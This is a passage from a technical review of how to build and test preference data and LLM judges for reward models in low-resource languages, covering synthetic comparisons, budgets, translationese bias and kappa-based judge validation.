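Suppose the score that speakers of a language would give a response is s + d, where s is the part they share with speakers of other languages and d is the part specific to them. Everyone may want a relevant and coherent answer, for example, but speakers of one language may prefer an indirect refusal where English-speaking annotators prefer a blunt one. With enough comparisons from other languages, a developer can estimate s as precisely as they like, but those comparisons contain no information about d, so a transferred reward model treats d as zero.

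Most of the experiments could not have detected this error. Hong and colleagues, like Ghosal and colleagues, tested on English comparisons translated with their labels, which makes d zero by design. Wu and colleagues used ratings of texts in each language, but they expect weaker transfer on tasks that depend on culture. People probably agree more about what makes a good summary than about what makes good advice on a family quarrel. Lin and colleagues warn that their method may carry the biases, norms and safety standards of well-resourced languages into others.

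Only speakers of the language can supply the preferences that the foreign data doesn't capture, and they can do so only by comparing responses that differ in the relevant quality. If all 100 comparisons contrast a formal response with an informal one, the developer can estimate how often speakers prefer formality to within about 10 percentage points. If only 10 of the 100 differ in formality, the margin is about 31 points. A developer with a small budget should therefore rely on the transferred model for relevance and coherence, to the extent that the test set shows it can judge them, and use the new comparisons for qualities that speakers may judge differently from the foreign annotators. Training on those comparisons last, as in the adaptation step of MAML, keeps the much larger foreign dataset from outweighing them.

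## Generating synthetic comparisons and what a fixed budget buys

Comparisons from other languages show what speakers of those languages prefer. A developer who needs comparisons for a particular language, domain or community can also have models produce them. In a synthetic comparison, a model writes the responses, chooses the label or does both, for about a hundredth of the price of a human comparison. The methods differ in what new information they give the reward model.

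### Labels from an LLM judge

The most common method replaces the annotator with an LLM judge. Banerjee and colleagues built about 105,000 comparisons for helpfulness this way, and about 110,000 for summarisation:

1. An open model with 8 billion parameters receives a randomly chosen persona, which serves only to vary the topics, and writes a user's side of a conversation or a forum post to summarise.
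2. The same model writes two responses, using different random seeds.
3. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judges the pair 32 times with the responses in random order, and the majority verdict becomes the label.

The generator often used the same few stock openings regardless of persona, and filters for length and repetition removed about half of its output. Writing the helpfulness conversations still cost only about $16, but judging them cost $1,053 because every pair needed 32 verdicts. With a single verdict, the price per pair would fall from one cent to about a twentieth of a cent.

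Individual verdicts matched the majority 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summarisation. The labels are therefore stable, but a judge with a fixed bias can give the same wrong answer 32 times. The labels reflect the judge's standard for a good response, so if the judge can't predict what a community prefers, a reward model can't learn it from them.

### West-of-N: the best and worst of many responses

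A developer without a stronger judge can use the current reward model to label new pairs and then train on these pseudo-labels. A naive version of this only trains the model on its own predictions. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to select the pairs whose labels are most likely to be correct. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a new comparison. The developer then trains a new reward model on the human and synthetic comparisons together.

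Suppose the policy writes five answers to the shop worker who wants a day off. For each one, the table gives the score that people's choices would imply and the score from a reward model that adds 2 points to any answer with headings.

| Response | People's score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: three clear sentences | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B: clear, but omits a step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: long page with headings | 0.2 | 2.2 |
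| D: headings, partly off topic | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| E: one vague sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reward model that had learned people's scores exactly would choose A as the best and D as the worst. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would prefer A to D 89% of the time. For two responses picked at random from the five, a person would agree with the reward model's preference only 71% of the time on average, so pairing the best response with the worst gives much less noisy labels.

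The reward model with the error chooses C as the best and E as the worst. It predicts that 85% of people would agree, but only 43% would. A filter that removes uncertain labels would probably keep this one. If the same thing happens on many prompts, headings win in many of the new reward model's training comparisons, and it learns the error from what looks like new evidence. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates.

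Pace and colleagues prove that if the predicted probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. The bound subtracts ε twice because the predictions may overrate the chosen pair and underrate the pair with the clearest true difference. The proof assumes that people would agree unanimously on that clearest pair. The guarantee is 80% when ε = 0.1, but only 8% in the example, where the predictions are wrong by up to 46 percentage points.

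The experiments used models that are now old. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers started with half of a human dataset, about 32,000 comparisons, and sampled 64 summaries per post. The win rates below compare best-of-64 selection with a single response from the policy, as judged by a separate model trained on held-out human choices.

| Training data | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
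| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pseudo-labels on random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Across the datasets, West-of-N improved results about as much as, or more than, adding the same number of human comparisons, even though it used no new human preferences. To explain this, Pace and colleagues point out that the human data compared responses that the policy would rarely write, while the new pairs consist of the policy's own responses. The method therefore improves coverage of the responses that the reward model will later have to score.

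The gains were smaller where the first reward model was less accurate. This is a serious limitation for a developer with little data, whose first reward model may have been trained on a few hundred comparisons instead of 32,000.

### LENS: new pairs without new text

An embedding is a language model's internal representation of a text. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, generate new embeddings directly and never write the responses they would stand for. Their method, LENS, works as follows:

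1. The language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding e.
2. A variational autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to compress e into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers z (16 in practice) and to reconstruct e from it. Training also pushes the distributions for preferred and rejected responses apart.
3. The method adds random noise η to z and decodes the result, which gives a new embedding ê = g(z + η), where g is the decoder.
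4. New preferred embeddings are paired with rejected ones, and a small network learns to score them with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The new pairs inherit the labels of the original pairs, and neither a person nor a model checks them. This assumes that a small change to a response rarely alters which of the two is better. Tao and colleagues prove a version of this assumption, showing that the true score gap of a new pair is at least the gap of the original pair, minus one term that grows with the noise and another that grows with the reconstruction error. Close comparisons are therefore the most likely to end up with a wrong label. If the original human label is wrong, every pair generated from it inherits the mistake.

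LENS expanded 1,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness into a dataset eight times as large. The researchers used a reward model trained on this dataset to choose the best of 16 responses, then scored the chosen responses with a strong open reward model. The average score was 2.20, compared with 1.43 without the extra data and 1.93 for the best method that generated text. If differences in these scores can be read as Bradley–Terry reward differences, people would prefer the response chosen with LENS to the one chosen without extra data about 68% of the time, and to the one chosen with generated text about 57% of the time. Generating the pairs took 0.2 hours with LENS, compared with 3.6 hours with text generation.

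The autoencoder was essential. Adding noise straight to the embeddings gave 1.46, almost no improvement.

Expanding a set of 100 human comparisons fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. That is a useful gain at almost no cost, but well short of the 1.43 reached with 1,000 human comparisons and no expansion. LENS helps a small network learn more from its labels, but it depends on embeddings that already capture what people care about. If a language model gives a polite and a rude sentence in some language nearly the same embedding, adding noise to the embeddings won't separate them.

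### GFRIEND and specialist domains

In medicine or law, a developer may be able to afford a few thousand expert labels. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) uses a language model's reasoning to get more training data from each label. It trains an LLM judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The model first learns to reason step by step from worked examples. It then judges each labelled pair many times, with varied prompts and random seeds and without seeing the expert's label. Judgements that match the label count as correct, and each correct judgement forms a training pair with each incorrect one. If two of five judgements are correct, one expert label yields 2 × 3 = 6 training pairs. If all five are correct, it yields none, so training concentrates on comparisons that are difficult for the model.

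A modified form of DPO then trains the model to produce the correct judgements. It gives more weight to pairs in which the model was confident, measured by perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens in the judgement. Perplexity is low when the model found its own text predictable. Confident and hesitant correct judgements receive levels of 2 and 1, and hesitant and confident incorrect ones −1 and −2. The weight of a pair is log(1 + exp(α · difference in level)). With α = 1, two confident judgements get a weight of 4.0 and two hesitant ones 2.1. A confident mistake therefore counts for more than a hesitant one.

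Zhao and colleagues tested the method on questions from iCliniq, an online medical consultation service. After training on 3,000 comparisons, the judge was right on 83.0% of 500 held-out ones, compared with 68.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same data. Without any training on the data, GPT-4o reached 81.0%, which is within the judge's margin of error. A developer who can send medical questions to a strong commercial model might therefore do as well without the labels, which would cost $12,000 at the physicians' price of $4 each. The method is more attractive to a hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers.

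The improvement over the ordinary reward model may be smaller than it appears. That baseline scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two general test sets, worse than guessing, although it had trained on 3,000 comparisons selected for quality. This suggests that something went wrong in its training. Surprisingly, neither the repeated sampling nor the weighting helped without the other. When the researchers removed either one, accuracy fell from 83.9% to between 66% and 68%, no better than the baseline on the same test.

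The paper names law and finance as further uses but tests neither. Law may be harder because the method treats every expert label as correct, and the lawyers in the JudgmentBench study chose the better output only about 67% of the time. Each wrong label would train the judge against sound reasoning.

### What $100 buys, and what $13,000 buys

In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, a synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation, while a human pair cost $1.30. Comparing methods on equal numbers of examples can mislead when prices differ this much, so they compared methods at equal cost. They trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first on the preferred responses and then with DPO.

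| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's responses with reference responses on 2,048 test prompts. The researchers ran every configuration twice, and the data sources ranked in the same order both times.

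Most of the models' gains in helpfulness came from the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data, and then the gains levelled off. Olmo-3-7B even got worse at $1,000, where its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues recommend counting unfinished responses, which costs almost nothing, to tell when a full evaluation is due.

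At the same budgets, human data barely changed the models' performance. The best human source tested, HelpSteer3, matched synthetic data only at $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen. Olmo still did better with synthetic data.

On summarisation, human data did not match synthetic data at any budget tested. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen reached 53% with 12,000 human pairs, which cost $15,600, well below its result with synthetic data.

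Varying the price of human labels between $1.00 and $1.60 made little difference. A much lower price would matter for helpfulness. At the 10 cents that Skywork paid for its cheapest labels, 10,000 human-labelled pairs would cost only as much as the largest synthetic budget tested. For summarisation, even free labels would not have closed the gap at the sizes tested.

### Why mixing the two did not help

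An obvious compromise is to buy some of each. If a share α of the budget goes to human data, the number of synthetic pairs for each human one is

((1 − α) / α) × (human price / synthetic price).

For helpfulness, a human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. An even split of the money therefore gives about 130 synthetic pairs per human pair, and a 90/10 split in favour of human data still gives about 14. The numbers come close only at a 99/1 split, which gives 1.3 synthetic pairs per human pair. On a $13,000 budget, that split gives 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 synthetic ones.

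Banerjee and colleagues tried splits from 95/5 to 99/1. Averaged over the two runs, almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and several did worse than both. Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons after training on mixtures, compared with 59% after training on human data alone, even though the mixtures contained nearly as many human pairs.

The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but dilution would explain a result between 59% and 72%, not one below both. The length of the summaries may help explain the low result. They averaged 37 tokens after training on mixed data, 92 after synthetic data and 213 after human data, so mixing apparently taught the models a brevity that neither source teaches alone.

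The experiment tested one way of combining the data, shuffling it all into one training run. A developer could instead train on synthetic pairs first and human pairs last, or buy human labels only where the judge is likely to be wrong. Banerjee and colleagues leave the second idea to future work.

### Why the synthetic data did so well

The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation. On summarisation, most of the improvement came from the first $100, which bought about 5,200 synthetic pairs, and 10,000 human pairs produced a smaller improvement than those 5,200 did.

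One likely reason is that the synthetic summaries were better written, since they came from a much newer model than the 2020 models behind the human dataset. Because the models were first trained to imitate the preferred responses, they could learn to write better from the synthetic data even if its labels were no more accurate. A separate reward model doesn't imitate responses, so it might gain less.

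The evaluation may also have favoured synthetic data. For summaries, the model that labelled the training pairs and the model that judged the results were both told, in much the same words, to look for coverage, accuracy and coherence, while the human annotators had followed their own guidelines. The judge agreed with two members of the research team 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% of the time on summarisation, which is close to how often the two agreed with each other. With 50 pairs per task, each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points. The test can rule out that the judge was useless, but not that it moderately preferred the kind of summary another LLM would choose.

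### When more synthetic labels add nothing

Liu and colleagues tested reward models directly and found unchecked data less useful. Adding 12 million public pairs, many labelled by language models, did not improve a reward model already trained on a small, carefully selected dataset. In a smaller experiment, having several strong LLMs check the added labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while having human annotators check them raised it by 2.3 points.

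The two studies are compatible. Banerjee and colleagues started from models with no preference training, which learned a great deal from an LLM judge before their improvement levelled off. Liu and colleagues started near that plateau, where another LLM's judgments added little new information.

Human labels can still go a long way if they guide the LLMs. Liu and colleagues repeat the following cycle eight times:

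1. They test the current reward model on human-labelled pairs and note the probability p that it gives to each human choice.
2. For each of these pairs, they retrieve similar unlabelled ones. They take eight if the model was wrong, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A choice predicted at 60% brings in four new pairs, and one predicted at 95% brings in one.
3. LLMs label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.
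4. The reward model trains on the new labels.

Showing the LLMs human examples improved the final score by 0.9 points over LLM labelling without them. Human checking improves it more, but LLMs with examples can label far more data. After the eight rounds, the finished reward model and the LLMs sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The final dataset has 26 million pairs, or roughly 260 for each human label. In an earlier version, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion.

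When the researchers reversed the labels on the rejected pairs and added them to the training data, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes for general benchmarks, but it is dangerous for a community whose preferences differ from the majority's. A reward model trained on everyone else's preferences would flag a pair that records a minority preference as mislabelled, and reversing the label would then record the opposite preference.

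### Who should write the two responses

A developer can create comparisons for a weak model without a judge by pairing a strong model's answer, marked as preferred, with the weak model's own answer, marked as rejected. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this method works badly for safety training.

The researchers trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using DPO on 10,000 prompts, and varied only where the responses came from. The source made little difference on general multiple-choice tests. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged between 56% and 58% accuracy with every method. They then repeated the training with safety prompts and measured how often the models gave fully harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

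The models were safest when trained on pairs of their own responses, with a reward model picking the best and the worst. This is West-of-N applied to DPO. Picking the best and worst from a pool of several models' responses was less effective. Pairing answers from GPT-4o or a larger open model with the trained model's own gave some of the worst results.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily the two responses can be told apart. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the smaller model's by a wide margin, and the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps. The model being trained had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, which is much easier than learning what makes an answer safe. Across the models and datasets, training on pairs that were easier to separate tended to go with more harmful answers from the trained model.

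The study did not train separate reward models, but such models could learn the same shortcut. A developer can check for it by training a simple classifier to pick the preferred response without seeing the prompt. If the classifier is right nearly every time, a reward model trained on the comparisons will probably learn the author's style. The synthetic data in the fixed-budget study avoided this problem because one model wrote both responses.

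### Weaker generators and weaker judges

All of these experiments used English or mostly English data and models that handle English well. In a language where the judge is less accurate, each of its labels contains less information. If a judge is right with probability q and its mistakes are random, the observed difference in win rate between two kinds of response is the true difference multiplied by 2q − 1. Estimating the true difference as precisely as with perfect labels then takes about 1/(2q − 1)² times as many pairs.

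| Judge's accuracy | Pairs needed for each perfectly labelled one | Cost at 1.02 cents a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | $0.02 |
| 70% | 6.3 | $0.06 |
| 60% | 25 | $0.26 |
| 54% | 156 | $1.59 |

The last row matches the accuracy of the open reward model that Ghosal and colleagues tested on safety items in Bodo. At that accuracy, synthetic labels cost more than human labels at $1.30, if the human labels are perfect. At 70% accuracy, synthetic labels are still about twenty times cheaper, so random mistakes alone would rarely be a reason to avoid them.

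More synthetic labels do not correct systematic mistakes. In Santali, where the same reward model did worse than chance, more of its labels would push training in the wrong direction. A judge can also be accurate overall but consistently wrong about one quality, such as how directly an answer should refuse a request. West-of-N and LENS would both copy that mistake into the new data.

A weak generator can produce poor comparisons even when the judge is good. If both responses contain grammatical errors, the comparison may show only which has fewer, and a reward model trained on it learns little about helpfulness. A generator that repeats stock phrases in English may have even less variety in a language that was rare in its training data. It may also never produce the kind of answer that speakers would prefer.

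Before spending a few hundred dollars on synthetic pairs, a developer can therefore test the judge in the same way as a reward model, on about 320 pairs labelled by speakers of the language. Those labels would cost around $420 at the crowdworker price. In some of the pairs, the two responses should differ mainly in qualities that speakers may judge differently from English-speaking annotators.

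## Making and judging comparisons in a low-resource language

A synthetic comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. In a low-resource language, there may be no available model that produces all of these well. Developers can fill the gaps by translating from English. The main approaches differ in how much they translate and which model writes the responses.

### From translated comparisons to generated ones

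The preferences in Okapi, the 2023 dataset that Lin and colleagues used for meta-learning, were fully translated from English, according to *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024). Dang and colleagues note that models without any preference training have since outperformed Okapi's, and suspect that translation was the cause. Translated text often keeps traces of the original language in its wording and grammar, which linguists call translationese. Translating the same pairs into every language also adds no new preferences.

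Dang and colleagues translated about 50,000 English prompts and had two models write new answers to each. Command R+, a multilingual model, answered directly in each of 23 languages. Command, which works mainly in English, answered in English, and a translation system converted its answers into the other 22 languages. A reward model then chose the better answer in each pair.

The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. This partly served the researchers' purpose, because they wanted the policy to learn to avoid translationese. But when the preferred response nearly always comes from the same source, the policy may learn little except to tell the two sources apart, the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in safety training. The 91% also doesn't prove that the reward model recognised translationese, because the translated answers came from a less capable model.

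With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the best policy had a win rate of 54.4% against Aya 23 8B, the model from which training started. Two equally good models would each win about half the time, so the improvement was a few points. Covering more languages helped: in languages absent from the training data, the win rate was 46.3% after training on 50,000 English prompts and 54.9% when the same number of prompts was spread over five languages.

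### Building contrasts from a model's own responses

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, have the policy write both responses itself. Their method, CroCo, works as follows:

1. A translation model converts 20,000 English prompts into each target language.
2. The policy writes 64 responses to each prompt.
3. A reward model scores them. Its comparisons were all in English, but the language model underneath it is multilingual.
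4. The response with the highest score becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is the response whose score is closest to μ − 2σ, where μ is the mean of the scores and σ their standard deviation.
5. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO.

If the scores for a prompt have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, CroCo uses the response closest to −1, two standard deviations below the mean, as the rejected response, even if another scored −4. West-of-N would use the response that scored −4. CroCo's rule comes from earlier research on English, which found that a moderately poor response works better in training than the worst one.

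The researchers tested CroCo on EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B in seven European languages. On open-ended prompts, one LLM judge preferred the CroCo-trained models to the originals in every language, with win rates of 54% to 58% for EuroLLM-9B and 56% to 66% for aya-3B. A second judge mostly gave smaller margins, and aya-3B's win rate was slightly below 50% in Danish and English. Training on translated example answers lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores on structured tests such as reading comprehension by 3.8 to 9.9 points, while CroCo changed them by between −1.3 and +1.2.

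EuroLLM-9B also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, the languages in the study that come closest to being low-resource. Only LLM judges evaluated the responses, with no check by native speakers, and the researchers did not measure how accurately the reward model ranks responses in each language.

When CroCo trains on several languages at once, it can pair a preferred response in one language with a rejected response in another. If the highest-scoring answer is in French and the rejected one is in Danish, the developer has to decide which of the two languages to use for the prompt. When the prompt was in the language of the preferred response, EuroLLM-9B's scores on the structured tests rose or stayed level in six of the seven languages. When it was in the language of the rejected response, scores fell by 1.1 to 4.7 points in six languages, most in French, probably because pairing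 a Danish prompt with a preferred French answer trains the policy to reply in the wrong language. Scores in the seventh language, Italian, rose by 7.3 points, which the researchers attribute to the small number of Italian tests and the high variance among them.

Pairing responses from different languages also requires scores that are comparable across languages. If a reward model scores one language too high, as Zhou and colleagues found, it may select responses for their language instead of their quality. In CroCo's data for EuroLLM-9B, average scores differed between languages by at most about 0.9 points, while the standard deviation within each language was about 6. Pairing responses only within one language avoids both problems.

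Training on the policy's own responses seems to matter more than who wrote the better text. EuroLLM-9B gained less when it trained on aya-3B's responses than on its own. In Dang and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning on the policy's fresh responses beat DPO by up to 10.6 points in average win rate, perhaps because the DPO pairs came from other models. A version of CroCo that generated new responses during training had no such advantage, but the researchers tested it only in Danish and with 16 responses per prompt.

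### Why a clumsy judge can train a fluent model

A judge for a low-resource language may understand it fairly well but write it badly. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tested whether such a judge can still train a fluent model. They started from a language model with extensive training on Norwegian text and used 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 128 translated prompts, and an LLM judge scored them. The score that counts in training is relative to the other responses to the same prompt:

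A = (score − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores.

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive A and lowers that of responses with a negative A.

The judge outputs only scores, so its own Norwegian never enters the training data. The policy already writes fluently, and training only shifts probability among responses it has written itself. Training on translated answers, by contrast, raises the probability of phrases that a Norwegian would not write. If the judge can't tell natural from clumsy phrasing, a clumsy response is about as likely to score above the mean as below it, so these errors largely cancel out over many prompts. They would not cancel out if the judge systematically gave clumsy text higher scores.

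The researchers tested the method with Mistral Nemo 12B as the judge, which shares its origin with the policy but writes much worse Norwegian. Five native speakers compared the fluency of responses to 100 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. The policy had a win rate of 91.8% against its own judge and 67.5% (with a margin of error of about 7 points) against a model trained on translated answers. The speakers found both responses equally fluent in a third of the comparisons with that second model, so training on translated answers had reduced fluency only to a limited extent. They did not rate helpfulness.

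The researchers repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer. The judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39% to 84%, but every policy scored between 92% and 94%. The correlation between judge and policy fluency was 0.07, so there was no sign that a less fluent judge produced a less fluent policy.

Norwegian is a favourable case because all eight judges scored at least 86% on a Norwegian reading test and could compare each response with a reference answer in English. The method also needs a language model that already writes the language well. In Bodo, where Ghosal and colleagues found that a reward model performed close to chance, a developer may have neither a competent judge nor a fluent model to train.

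### Scoring responses with a checklist

A judge may find it easier to answer several narrow questions than to give one verdict on overall quality. Sha and Zhu (2026), in *Verifying the Subjective*, use this idea to extend reinforcement learning from tasks with checkable answers to open-ended ones. Their checklist divides the evaluation into general reasoning steps and task-specific criteria. A model writes a critique that follows the checklist and explains its judgements. The reward combines the quality of the reasoning with language consistency, and rewarding consistency discourages the policy from switching to another language.

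For the shop worker who wants a day off, a checklist might cover whether the response names the person to contact, gives the steps in order and suggests a suitably respectful way to ask. If each item counted equally, a response that met two of the three would score 0.67. As in the Norwegian experiment, training compares each response with others to the same prompt.

Sha and Zhu tested the method on seven categories of subjective task in 50 low-resource languages. They report substantial improvements in reasoning and response quality, particularly where ordinary reward models do badly. A checklist also makes a judge easier to correct, because native speakers can see which criterion it got wrong. But the judge still has to understand the response, and a checklist written with English-speaking users in mind may omit something that other speakers care about, so speakers of the language should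 write or revise it.

### How well judges agree with native speakers

Many researchers use LLM judges in languages where nobody has tested them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but often not in the languages where a test was most needed. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and compared it with human ratings only in English. In three papers, researchers used a judge to evaluate text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá, without checking the judge at all.

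When researchers did compare judges with people, they found less agreement in low-resource languages. In a 2024 study by Watts and colleagues, cited in the review, agreement fell when the judge scored one response at a time, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Bengali is among the world's most widely spoken languages, so having many speakers does not guarantee a reliable judge. The study also found lower agreement on responses that involved cultural knowledge. In another study, covering nine languages, GPT-4 tended to give high scores where people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

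The review also reports that judges' verdicts agreed across 25 languages with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This figure does not measure how well the verdicts match native speakers' choices. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency.

The reviewed papers had all appeared by November 2025, so newer judges may do better. *MENLO*, a dataset of 6,423 human-labelled comparisons in 47 language varieties, showed that LLM judges improved significantly when they compared two responses side by side and followed a structured rubric, but they still did worse than human annotators. Further training with reinforcement learning improved them substantially, though some discrepancies with human judgement remained.

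### A preference for translated-sounding text

Some of the errors are systematic. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, asked GPT-4o to choose between a text by a human author and a version that a machine had translated into another language and back. They used 200 items in each of 30 languages and showed every pair in both orders. Their measure of bias is

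S = (items on which the judge chooses the machine version in both orders) / (items on which it chooses the same version in both orders).

If a judge chooses consistently on 150 of the 200 items and picks the machine version on 60 of those, S is 40%. The judge still picks the human version more often, but if the human version is always better, 40% of its consistent choices are wrong. GPT-4o's S was low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones.

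The judge tended to choose the machine version when the underlying model's internal representation of it was closer to English, and when its wording was easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, so they do not prove what causes the bias.

Models can show a similar preference without being asked to judge. For *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) collected 600 sentences from film and television subtitles whose machine translations sounded unnatural, and a Swedish speaker wrote a better version of each. For "Poor little thing", said to comfort someone, the machine translation uses *sak*, a word for objects, where a Swede would say *Din stackare* ("you poor one"). The smaller language models they tested often gave the unnatural version a higher probability than the human one. The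 human version received the higher probability more often when the researchers left out the English original.

An English reference answer helps a weak judge check the content of a response, but it may also make the judge favour literal phrasing. Samuel and colleagues gave their judges English references, and the policy showed no visible loss of fluency, perhaps because its responses contained little translationese for the judges to reward. The risk is greater when only one response in a pair is a translation, because a biased judge may prefer it for its style.

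Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called DIBJudge. It adds two small networks that turn the text into separate internal representations. One representation keeps only what the judge needs for its verdict. The other learns to capture the two suspected shortcuts, closeness to English and predictability. A penalty discourages the two from containing the same information, and only the first one feeds into the verdict. The total loss is

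L = L(task) + β L(compression) + γ L(bias) + λ L(separation),

where the first term rewards correct verdicts, the second limits how much information the first representation holds, the third trains the other representation on the shortcuts, and the fourth is the penalty. The weights β, γ and λ set the balance between them.

On three sets of texts, DIBJudge reduced S by an average of 80%, 56% and 75% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. With 8 billion parameters, it was also more accurate than the judge of the same size that Anugraha and colleagues trained on the same data, scoring 91.4% against 88.6% on M-RewardBench and 87.5% against 85.3% on a benchmark that includes comparisons by native speakers.

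The correction has not yet been shown to bring a judge closer to speakers' preferences in a low-resource language. The bias test always counts the human text as correct, and back-translation can damage a text's meaning as well as its style. The correction also requires access to the judge's weights, so developers cannot apply it to commercial models such as GPT-4o. Native speakers can test a judge built on any model.

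### Choosing a route and testing the judge

How to make comparisons depends mainly on which models can write the language. Native speakers can check this by reading a few dozen responses from each candidate. If the policy writes fluently, the developer can sample responses from it and have a judge compare them. If only a larger model does, that model can write both responses in each pair, so that differences in style between models don't reveal which response is labelled better. If no model writes the language acceptably, translated prompts can still be useful, but people will have to write some of the responses as well as compare them.

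The developer then produces about 300 test pairs the same way the chosen route would, because an easier test set would overstate the judge's accuracy. Two native speakers label every pair independently, without knowing which model wrote which response or what the judge chose. In the Norwegian study, each speaker took 15 to 20 hours to compare 300 pairs for fluency, so two speakers might need 30 to 40 hours in total. The review recommends recording the annotators' language skills, their expertise and the population they represent. It also recommends keeping simpler automatic measures where they exist, because these can catch responses in the wrong language variety.

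The share of pairs on which judge and speaker agree can be misleading. Suppose each pair contains one response written directly in the language and one translated from English, with the following results.

| | Speaker prefers direct response | Speaker prefers translated response |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers direct response | 222 | 48 |
| Judge prefers translated response | 18 | 12 |

They agree on 222 + 12 = 234 of the 300 pairs, or 78%. But the speaker prefers the direct response 80% of the time and the judge 90% of the time, so they would often agree even if their choices were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

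κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so κ = (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.15. The approximate 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.33, which includes zero. A judge that always chose the direct response would agree with the speaker on 80% of pairs, more often than this judge, but its kappa would be 0. This judge chose the translation in only 12 of the 60 pairs in which the speaker preferred it.

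Kappa depends on how the developer records the choices. If the responses appear in random order and the developer records only whether each rater chose the first or the second, chance agreement is 50%. The same verdicts then give a kappa of 0.56, which hides the problem. The developer should therefore label each choice by the property that could serve as a shortcut, such as the response's source, length or formality, and calculate kappa from those labels.

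The judge's kappa can be compared with the kappa between the two speakers. If the speakers agree on 84% of pairs and each prefers the direct response 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and κ is 0.50. A judge at 0.15 is far below that, so the developer should not use its labels yet. Clarifying the rubric, changing the judge or leaving out the English reference might help. The developer should test the final choice on new pairs, because when several judges are compared on the same 300 pairs, the best one's lead may be partly due to chance.

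If the judge agrees with the speakers nearly as well as they agree with each other, the developer can collect a first batch of synthetic comparisons. If the judge is reliable on most pairs but fails on one quality, such as politeness, people can label the pairs that depend on that quality and the judge can label the rest. If kappa stays near zero, more synthetic labels would add mostly noise, and the money is better spent on human comparisons.

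## Generating comparisons for a community, and checking that they represent it

An LLM judge that agrees with two native speakers can still misrepresent other speakers of the language. To generate comparisons for a whole community, a developer needs evidence of what its members value. Social scientists have collected such evidence in many countries, but it consists of answers to multiple-choice questions, which a reward model can't learn from directly.

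### Turning survey answers into comparisons

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to convert survey answers into synthetic comparisons. The answers came from the Integrated Values Survey, in which interviewers asked 156,658 people in 92 countries a shared set of questions.

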